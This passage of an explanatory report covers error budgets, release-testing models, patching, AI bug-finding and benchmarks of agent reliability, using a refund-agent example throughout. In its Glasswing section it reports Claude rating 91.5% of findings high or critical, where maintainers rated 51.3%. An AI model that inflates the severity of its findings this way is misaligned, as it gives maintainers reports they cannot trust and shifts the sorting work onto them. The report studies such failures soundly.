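Measuring whether answers are right is harder because somebody has to judge them. Suppose the refund shop handles 20,000 refunds in four weeks and wants 99% of them to be right, so its budget is 200 wrong refunds. Its staff check a random 500. If the agent is exactly on target, they should find about five errors. Stopping releases whenever they found more than five would mean stopping 38% of the time even when the agent was on target. Waiting until they found ten would cut false alarms to about 3%, but would miss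 a doubling of the error rate almost half the time.

A language model could check all 20,000 refunds, but its false alarms would be counted as the agent's errors. If it caught every wrong refund and also flagged 2% of the correct ones, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would seem to have a rate of about 3%. The shop could subtract the expected false alarms if it knew their rate and rechecked it whenever either model changed.

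Customer complaints are easier to collect, but they arrive late and miss some errors. Customers who receive too little may take two weeks to complain, and those who receive too much probably never will. A team that releases daily could ship 14 more versions before the first complaints counted against its error budget, and would then have to work out which version was at fault. That can be difficult even when the measurements are prompt. In another of Google Cloud's scenarios, an update makes 0.15% of requests fail, which uses one and a half times the error budget each month, and engineers try several repairs over several weeks without finding the cause.

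Repeated test runs, like those Rabanser and colleagues use, can give an earlier warning. But they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so a shop would probably want to use tests to decide whether to release a version and checks on real refunds to decide whether to keep releasing.

### Failures that should not share a budget

A single budget also counts every failure equally, however severe. If the refund agent showed 30 customers' bank details to strangers, that would be 30 failures out of an allowance of 200, or 15% of the budget, which is too little to require a written review under Thurgood's policy. Google's engineers would shut a service down over a leak like this, as in their contacts example, but they would base that decision on the harm, not the budget.

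In September 2024, a newly released background job at GitLab deleted 1,456 users that it should have kept, according to GitLab's *2024 September Incidents and resulting PCL / FCL* (2024). GitLab's error budget counts such a job as a success as long as it doesn't crash. The company graded the incident by severity instead, and someone requested a feature change lock.

Frequent events can also outweigh rarer ones in an error budget. GitLab's *Feature Category Summary for Error Budgets* records that when engineers tried adding database measurements to the teams' budgets in 2023, there were so many that they dominated the calculation. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting every call to a model or tool. If each refund takes 20 calls and only the last call fails in a wrong refund, a 2% rate of wrong refunds looks like a 0.1% rate of failed calls.

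One remedy is to weight each failure by its cost, so that a $500 mistake uses 100 times as much of the budget as a $5 one. This is sensible when the developer knows the costs, but less useful for rare disasters. A developer that accepts one serious leak per million conversations and handles 20,000 conversations a month should expect about one leak every four years at that rate. The budget would look untouched for most of that time, whether the true risk was acceptable or several times too high.

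GitLab's severity rule handles such cases better because one incident is enough to trigger it, but it also acts only after the harm. For irreversible failures, developers need limits that apply before release, such as a gate or a cap on what the agent may pay. An error budget is best suited to tolerable failures that happen often enough to measure.

### Do speed and stability conflict?

Another objection is that error budgets assume a trade-off between speed and stability that doesn't exist. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that joined Google Cloud in 2018, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off a myth. The report measures speed by *throughput*, which covers how often a team deploys changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed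 deployment. It measures *instability* by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to incidents.

DORA sorted its respondents into seven groups by these measures and others, such as burnout. The two best groups, each with 20% of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability. Another 10% struggled with both. The usual explanation is that small, frequent releases are easier to test and to undo when something breaks. Automated tests also help speed and stability.

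This is good evidence that fast teams can be stable, but it doesn't show that an individual team can avoid choosing between features and reliability. A team with skilled engineers and good tests may do better on both measures than a weaker team and still have to decide whether to spend its next month on exchanges or duplicate-payment checks. Throughput also doesn't measure capability, since a team that ships ten hardening patches a day has high throughput but adds no features. DORA's finding is mainly about how to release changes, whereas an error budget also affects which changes to make.

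The objection is stronger against long freezes. If developers keep writing features during a four-week freeze, they end it with four weeks of changes to release that haven't been tested together, whereas DORA's research supports releasing in small batches. A better response to an overspent error budget may be to keep making small releases but fill them with repairs, which is closer to GitLab's version of the rule than to Google's sample policy.

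### What AI-assisted coding has done to both

AI coding tools provide a partial test, because they make changes easier to write but not necessarily easier to check. For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The share of respondents using AI rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025 (TechTarget, 2025), and median use was two hours a day (RedMonk, 2025).

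In 2024, DORA found that greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and more instability. In 2025, greater use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA estimated these effects on a standardized scale with 89% credible intervals, which are ranges that have an 89% probability of containing the true value under its model. The effects were modest, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule out that teams with heavy AI use differed in other ways.

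Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. That explanation is hard to reconcile with calling the trade-off a myth. Google created error budgets in response to much the same pressure. The two views are compatible if good engineering removes the conflict over the years but teams still face it from month to month.

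DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organizations will have a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI. Its sample calculator assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime, according to InfoQ (2026). These assumed figures help show how AI could affect an error budget. If a team also releases 120 changes in the time it used to release 100, its failures rise from 5 to 7.2, an increase of 44%. Unless each failure becomes shorter or affects fewer users, the team will use up its budget sooner.

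DORA appears to have paused its annual survey in 2026, according to Waydev, a company that sells engineering analytics. Newer evidence comes from CircleCI (2026), which sells software that runs automated builds and tests. It analysed nearly 28 million runs from more than 22,000 organizations in September 2025. Average activity was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the median team's rose by only 4%. The main branch is the shared version of the code that teams normally release from, and its success rate had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, according to Thoughtworks, the report's sponsor. Teams took 72 minutes on average to recover from a failure.

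By August 2026 this had partly reversed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported on CircleCI's data from a further 22 million runs. Main-branch success rates had recovered from their low and teams were repairing failures sooner, but most teams were still not delivering software faster. Developers were starting more work than they could review and merge.

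CircleCI's figures are compatible with DORA's, because a failed test run often means that a team caught a fault before release, whereas DORA counts faults that needed repair after deployment. CircleCI's analysis doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Still, both sources suggest that AI has reduced the effort of writing code more than the effort of checking it. An error budget remains useful because it limits what a team releases, however quickly the team writes code. But a freeze becomes more awkward, since more features will be waiting when it ends.

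## Releasing first and patching later: what cheap updates do to the choice

An error budget helps developers decide when to pause releases to a service that people already use. They also have to decide how long to test a new version before anyone uses it. Waiting to find every fault is usually wasteful, because developers can repair faults after release with a software change called a *patch*. But it is hard to decide how many faults to leave for later.

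### When to stop testing

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel derived a rule that weighs another day of testing against the faults that customers would otherwise meet. Suppose a program starts with *a* faults, and testers have the same small chance, *b*, of finding any remaining fault on a given day. After *t* days they should have found about

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

faults. They find new ones at a rate of *ab*e^(−*bt*) a day, which falls as fewer remain.

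The costs, as *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) sets them out, are *c*₁ for fixing a fault during testing, *c*₂ for fixing one in use, and *c*₃ for a day of testing. If customers eventually meet every remaining fault, the expected cost of releasing after *T* days is

*c*₁*m*(*T*) + *c*₂(*a* − *m*(*T*)) + *c*₃*T*.

One more day of testing costs *c*₃ and saves *c*₂ − *c*₁ on each fault it turns up. The total is lowest when the cost and the saving are equal, so the developer should stop testing when

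*ab*e^(−*bT*) = *c*₃/(*c*₂ − *c*₁).

Suppose the refund agent's software has 100 faults and testers find 5% of the remaining ones each day. Testing costs 4 a day, including the cost of delay. A fault costs 1 to fix before release and 5 if it appears in use, so catching it early saves 4. Testing is therefore worthwhile until the number of faults found each day falls from about five to one. That takes about 32 days, and the shop then releases the software with about 20 faults still in it.

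| Cost of a fault in use | Stop when testers find | Days of testing | Faults left at release | Total cost | Total cost without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 a day | 4 | 80 | 198 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 a day | 32 | 20 | 309 | 500 |
| 21 | 0.2 a day | 64 | 4 | 438 | 2,100 |

When faults that appear after release cost little to deal with, testing before release saves little. At a cost of 2, the best plan saves only 1% compared with releasing immediately, and below 1.8 the best plan is not to test at all.

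The number of faults left at release is *c*₃/(*b*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)), regardless of how many there were at the start. If the software began with 200 faults, the shop would test for 14 more days and still release it with 20. So a target such as "fix 90% of known faults" would be a poor substitute for the rule.

In this example, underestimating *c*₂ is also more expensive than overestimating it. If the shop tests for 4 days because it thinks a fault costs 2, but the true cost is 21, it pays 1,718 instead of 438. If it tests for 64 days because it thinks a fault costs 21, but the true cost is 2, it pays 362 instead of 198. The extra cost of guessing too low is about eight times that of guessing too high, so a developer who is unsure should test for longer.

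### Why a larger market favours earlier release

Okumoto and Goel take the costs as given, but Arora, Caulkins and Telang examine how those costs depend on market size in *Sell First, Fix Later* (working paper 2003, journal version 2006). A manufacturer has to pay to repair each copy of a physical product, while a software company writes a patch once and can send it to another customer for almost nothing. But delaying a release costs more in a larger market, because more customers go without the product. A company with more customers therefore has more reason to release early and repair later.

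Suppose the daily cost of testing is mostly the value that customers lose by waiting, so it grows with the number of customers. With 1,000 customers, testing costs 4 a day, and a fault left in use costs 4 more than fixing it early, as before. The table uses the release rule to show how long the developer should test, and how many faults it should leave, under three assumptions about that extra cost.

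| Customers | Developer repairs every copy | Developer writes one patch | One patch, but half the extra cost was harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 days, 20 faults | 32 days, 20 faults | 32 days, 20 faults |
| 2,000 | 32 days, 20 faults | 18 days, 40 faults | 26 days, 27 faults |
| 5,000 | 32 days, 20 faults | 0 days, 100 faults | 22 days, 33 faults |

In the last column, the harm grows with the number of customers, but the cost of writing the patch does not. The developer should test for about 18 days however large the market is. Cheap patches justify releasing at once only if customers lose very little before the patch arrives. The last column is the most realistic for a refund agent, which can make the same mistake with thousands of customers in an afternoon.

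*Sell First, Fix Later* also reaches the surprising conclusion that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A monopolist typically charges prices that put some customers off, so it sells to fewer people than would be socially best and has less reason to release early. When Arora and colleagues add a second company to their model, the company with the more valued product releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company spends more on patching it.

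That conclusion is hard to apply to products that harm people who didn't buy them. The shop chooses the refund agent, but its customers lose money when the agent makes a mistake. If each fault costs 21 in total but only 5 of that falls on the developer, the developer will release the software with 20 faults when 4 would be best. The extra harm could easily outweigh a monopolist's tendency to wait too long.

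The choice also depends on who runs the software. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a company bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software for its customers than when they run it themselves. Most AI assistants are run by their providers. By the release rule, bearing more of that cost is a reason to test for longer, but being able to fix the software for every customer at once is a reason to release sooner.

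### Patches that fail or never arrive

The release rule assumes that repairs work. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) tested this for Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Of the sampled fixes for faults found after release, between 14.8% and 24.4% were wrong and affected users. For faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39%. A refund agent that pays twice when the payment server is slow has a fault of this kind. Unfamiliarity with the code was a common problem, with 27% of the wrong fixes coming from programmers who had never worked on the files.

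These are large, complicated programs, so the average may be lower. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, who studies software quality, that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, though the share has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured applications. Fixing one *regression*, a loss of something that used to work, can also cause another, and Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examine such cases in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*.

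If one in five patches fails and only needs redoing, the release rule changes modestly. The cost of a fault in use rises from 5 to 6.25, and the best testing time rises from 32 days to 38. But a failed patch can also break functions that worked for everyone. If each failed patch costs 50, the average cost of a fault in use rises to 15, and the best testing time rises to 57 days, which leaves only 6 faults.

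AI models are probably harder to patch safely than ordinary programs. Engineers usually can't fix a fault in a model by correcting a single line of code. Instead, they retrain the model or reword its instructions, and either can change its answers to unrelated requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic both learned from faulty updates to their assistants.

A patch also has to reach users. Microsoft released one for a critical Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries, according to August, Dao and Kim. They also cite 2014 figures showing that fewer than 29% of Windows systems stayed up to date.

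Automatic updates have made this less of a problem, and a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. A faulty patch would spread just as widely, so it makes sense to try it on a small share of users first and keep the old version ready. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot make people replace the copies they have downloaded.

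### Faults nobody reports

Users also find faults that testers miss, an advantage of early release that the simple rule leaves out. August and Niculescu (2013) study release dates for companies that collect error reports from users' machines. They quote a 2002 memo in which Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, said such reports had let the first major update to Windows XP address 29% of errors involving the system and the programs running on it. A company that gets good reports from many users might reasonably release sooner than it would under the rule.

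Releasing first and patching later works best for faults that are easy to notice, such as crashes. It works less well for faults that make a system overpay customers, because customers rarely complain about them and small losses can add up. A fault that loses a shop $10 a day costs $140 if somebody reports it after two weeks, but almost $11,000 if nobody notices for three years.

Some flaws last much longer than three years. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* described a configuration flaw that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. One setting made users prove their identity with a certificate. Another was only meant to delay that check, but it turned the check off. The software accepted both settings together without a warning, so administrators had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

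Releasing earlier does little to uncover faults that users can't see or won't report. Developers should therefore look for these faults separately, using testers or regular checks of real cases.

### Harm that a patch cannot undo

The rule can account for irreversible failures, such as a leak of bank details, by including their expected cost. *A software cost model with error removal times and risk costs* does this with a separate risk cost for failures, and it also includes the time repairs take.

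If a fault in use normally costs 5 but has a 1% chance of causing an extra loss of 1,600, its average cost is 21, and the shop should test for 64 days instead of 32. But a shop that releases software with 20 such faults has about an 82% chance of never seeing the large loss, and might conclude from experience that a fault costs 5 and that 32 days of testing is enough.

Yamada and Osaki (1985), in *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems*, look for the cheapest release date that also meets a minimum standard of reliability. Suppose 5 of the refund agent's 100 faults would do irreversible harm, and the shop wants a 90% chance that customers run into none of them in the first 30 days. If customers find faults as quickly as testers do, the shop has to test for about 72 days, even if the average cost of a fault would justify only 32.

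A minimum standard seems better when the harm is hard to price, as with a leak of bank details, because the shop doesn't have to put a figure on it. The shop still has to estimate how many of the faults are dangerous. A cap on refunds doesn't depend on that estimate. It also makes earlier release safer by lowering the cost of faults that nobody has found yet.

### How AI changes the search for faults

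AI has made many faults much easier to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which are faults that make software break a rule it should follow. Anthropic's researchers gave models the unrepaired code and asked them to find inputs that made it behave differently from the repaired version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

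Some of that progress may come from memory, since Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the scores were zero, one and five, which is a smaller but still clear gain.

The same researchers found that models find many more bugs when they know what the software is supposed to do. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reviewing code without help, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code should obey. This is another reason to write requirements down early, as Lavin and colleagues recommend for machine learning projects. A shop that has defined what counts as a wrong refund can ask a model to look for ways to cause one.

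In the release rule, faster searching raises *b*. If testers find 50% of the remaining faults a day instead of 5%, at the same daily cost, the shop should stop testing after about 8 days, with 2 faults left. It can release much sooner and with a tenth as many faults, so it has less need to choose between speed and reliability.

But the rule also assumes that repairs keep up with fault finding. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015), which uses the same fault-finding equation, lists the assumption that work on removing a fault starts as soon as the software fails. In the original 32-day plan, engineers never had to repair more than five faults a day. With the faster search, they would have to repair 98 faults in 8 days. If they can repair only five a day, they need about 20 days, so a tenfold improvement in finding faults cuts the schedule by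 a bit more than a third.

Attackers can use the same models, which makes security faults riskier to leave in released software. A flaw that might once have gone unnoticed for years is now more likely to be exploited before the patch arrives. Because faults are easier to find, developers have a reason to finish testing sooner but also to leave fewer faults behind.

### Why repairs have not kept up

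Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with its models, shows how far patching can lag behind discovery. By May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

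The backlog then grew. In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 it had yet to report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). These figures exclude 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Since September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

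The ledger's count of patched findings is probably too low. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202. Anthropic also updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and more than half of the 4,866 reports were added after September, so maintainers may not have had long to act on them. But even if the true number of fixes were twice the ledger's count, more than nine in ten of the flaws would still be unpatched.

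Part of the reason is that a maintainer who receives a report has to work out whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether somebody has already reported it. Then somebody has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

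Claude's severity ratings were not much help in deciding what to repair first, because Claude rated nearly everything as urgent and maintainers had to do the sorting themselves. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical.

Anthropic can search more code by buying more computing power, but volunteers with limited time maintain much open-source software. Suppose a maintainer spends four hours finding a fault and six confirming it, repairing it and releasing the fix. Automated search that removes the first four hours cuts the work per fault by 40%. But if it also produces ten times as many reports, the maintainer has 60 hours of work instead of the original 10.

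Repairs are easier when the organization that finds the faults also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and Techzine also reports that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for business customers, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. AI can therefore speed up repairs too, at least where engineers know the code and can release the patch themselves. Developers of AI agents can do this for their own software, but not for the outside tools and libraries their agents depend on.

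Some hardening also avoids the queue. TechRadar describes work in which Anthropic looked for code that software exposes unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the server checked whether it allowed the feature. The maintainers responded with a version that blocked people who had not logged in from reaching about 20% of the code. A single change like this protects against every undiscovered flaw in the code it closes off. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to remove its access to any account or tool it doesn't need.

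### Proof instead of repair

Developers could avoid many patches if they could prove before release that a fault is impossible. In *formal verification*, an engineer states exactly what a program should do, and a proof checker, itself a small program, confirms each step of an argument that the code does it. The obstacle has been the labour required. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code.

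Kleppmann's *Prediction* argued in December 2025 that AI would change these economics. A language model can invent a false step in a proof without doing damage, because the proof checker rejects the step and the model tries again. Much of the predicted change has since happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published with the company Theorem in October 2026, reports security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

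The researchers started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests check only the inputs they run, even if there are a billion of them. Claude instead proved that each of 239 fuzz tests would end normally for any input under 64 megabytes, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also patched bugs that came up during the work.

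Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the change somewhat, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The 123-library proofs establish only that particular test programs don't crash or misuse memory, in a model of one type of computer running one task at a time, so a library could pass and still return the wrong answer. "Does not crash" also means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to specify separately what each one should do.

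Google DeepMind has since come closer to a proof like seL4's. Its researchers used AI agents to verify the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal against a specification, and the proof took about 6.5 million lines of code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. People still set the scope, worked on the specifications and reviewed the 1% of the code that the agents flagged.

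As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove takes up more of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that AI can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. In one example, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies the first equation, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services and stands to gain if customers worry about this, but the example is easy to check.

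For the refund shop, the most useful proofs would cover the ordinary software around the agent. Engineers can state precisely that the payment program must never pay the same order twice or exceed a limit, and AI may soon make proving this cheap enough for a small developer. Like other hardening outside the model, these proofs would still hold after the model changed. A proof that the agent always interprets the refund policy correctly is much further off, because someone would first have to define the correct answer to every request a customer might make. Developers still have to rely on tests for that part of the system, and on patches for what the tests miss.

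## Measuring whether more capable agents are more reliable

Nobody can yet prove that a model will read a refund policy correctly, so a shop that switches to a new model has to test whether it is more reliable than the old one or only more capable. A typical benchmark score can't show this, because it is the average success rate from a single run of each task. Rabanser and colleagues designed their study to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

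Each model worked through two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that most people can answer but take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent must leave the booking database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

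The agents attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways, including the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had another model, GPT-4o, check the record for broken rules.

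### What the scores mean

*Consistency* covers whether an agent's repeated runs end the same way, involve similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money. *Robustness* is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. A refund agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests scores 0.75.

*Predictability* has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. *Discrimination* is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its successes from its failures.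 The study combines both parts in a Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.

*Safety* is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that shows one customer in 100 somebody else's bank details would score 0.99 even if those violations were rated at the highest severity. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the unweighted average of the other three dimensions, and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning.

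### Four successes out of five

For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent passes in four of five runs (*p* = 0.8) scores 0.36, and one that it passes in three of five scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent passes every run or fails every run.

The score distinguishes a refund agent that always fails on the same requests from one that fails at random, even if both succeed 80% of the time.

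| | Always right on 80% of requests | 80% chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Right at least once in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |
| Right all five times | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Success at least once in five tries is a sensible measure when somebody can check the answers and keep the best, as a programmer can by running tests on code. An agent handling refunds gets one try per customer, and the refund is paid before anyone can compare answers, so success on all five tries is much closer to what matters to the shop.

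With only five runs, the outcome consistency score comes out too high, so an agent that passes or fails by coin toss averages 0.2 instead of 0. An agent also gets full marks for failing consistently. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-best outcome consistency.

The researchers also corrected the formula after readers found a mistake in it. The original version gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues reported that the earlier scores ranged from 30% to 75%. The study no longer uses these figures to measure consistency, but they are easy to interpret because each is the share of tasks that an agent either passed in all five runs or failed in all five.

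### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. GAIA may be harder to do reliably because an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways than one with a fixed set of booking tools.

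The tracker's scores also allow a comparison by capability. The table averages them for the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
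| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 85% | 97% |

Calibration and rule-following improved most. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved much less, and on GAIA some of the newest models scored lower on it than older ones. The most accurate agent, at 80%, broke a rule on only about 1% of tasks, but its discrimination was 0.54, tied for the lowest of any agent, so its confidence gave almost no indication of when it was wrong.

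Consistency also improved little. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Some of the smaller models' consistency must also come from failing the same tasks every time.

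Most models were almost perfectly robust to broken tools, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers injected faults into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the test ran this way, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as lasting failures. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search.

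### How far to trust the scores

The study covers two sets of tasks, and each task in the customer-service set accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Each set used one agent design, meaning one way of giving the model tools and feeding back results. A design with better retries or checks could give different results. A review of the earlier version on PREreview, a site where researchers post reviews of preprints, makes this point strongly, arguing that retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints are the main ways practitioners make agents reliable. The study measures models with rather little of what this report calls hardening.

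The same reviewer objects to weighting the measures equally, since a bank should care far more about harmful errors than about uneven running costs. The reviewer also objects to using one AI model to judge how much harm another has done. Some of the measures may also overlap, which would count the same property twice in the overall score.

Another problem is that some of the gain in calibration, the biggest success in the table, is probably just the gain in accuracy. Every agent in the study was badly overconfident on τ-bench, and an overconfident agent's calibration score can rise simply because it gets more answers right. For example, an agent that always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.4 if it is right 30% of the time and 0.9 if it is right 80% of the time, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy can't explain the whole gain, since Claude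 Opus 4.7 consistently understated its confidence on GAIA. Discrimination doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, which makes its slow progress one of the study's more convincing findings.

Whether the improvement in overall reliability is "small" depends on the scale. Between the two groups in the table, the error rate falls by about two thirds, from 67% to 23%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 44%, from 0.27 to 0.15. Measured this way, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

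### Does enough capability make reliability work unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for putting all development effort into capability, but only for agents that are close to perfect. The argument is that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain every time. If models are heading there anyway, reliability would follow from capability.

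Arithmetic supports them. If an agent succeeds in 99% of its attempts and runs each task five times, at most 5% of tasks can include a failure, so it must be consistent. At 80% accuracy, the share of tasks it passes all five times could be anything from none to 80%. The agents in the study had an accuracy of 80% or below.

They argue less convincingly that models will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. A shop's refunds do not get harder each year, so a model could fail at every new benchmark and still become nearly perfect at handling them. The shop would then have got its reliability from capability.

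In their essay on the study, Rabanser and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a 1% error rate is low enough to tolerate even if the errors are unpredictable. They answer that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They reject a straight-line projection of their own data, which reaches perfect reliability in about three years, because they expect each extra nine (such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%) to be as hard to gain as the last. The growth curves from weapons testing support this expectation.

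The objection is best tested on tasks that are already easy, using models that are already very good.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one variant also solved the other three.

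The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they succeeded at least once in every family of questions, so they had the necessary ability. But when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Part of that drop is expected even if errors are random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time.

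The questions are also harder for models than a fair sample of easy questions would be, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The results therefore don't show that a leading model would mishandle 14% of a shop's simple requests. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to an agent that reads order records. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text.

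These results support both sides. The gap between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded every time was 80 percentage points for the worst of the 18 models and under 8 for the best. Better models were far more reliable on the same questions, as the objection predicts. But even on questions well within their ability, the best models fell well short of the 99.9% that Rabanser and colleagues want for unsupervised work.

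Longer jobs leave more room for partial success. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agents 842 professional tasks, each with requirements for both the result and the procedure. The agents met 70% to 86% of the individual requirements but met all of them on only 13% to 41% of tasks, much as small failures add up over many steps. They were worse at following the procedure than at producing the result. A refund agent with this weakness might pay the right amount without checking who the customer was, and a test that covered only the payment would pass it.

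Li and colleagues also tested giving agents written procedures from human experts. The procedures raised the share of individual requirements met by about 5 to 7 percentage points for strong and weak models alike. But the share of tasks with every requirement met rose by 19 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by only 6 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model is more often one mistake away from meeting every requirement, so removing that mistake completes more tasks. If this holds more widely, a capability upgrade would make further reliability work more valuable, which is a reason to do both rather than wait.

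### Task length at 50% and 80% success

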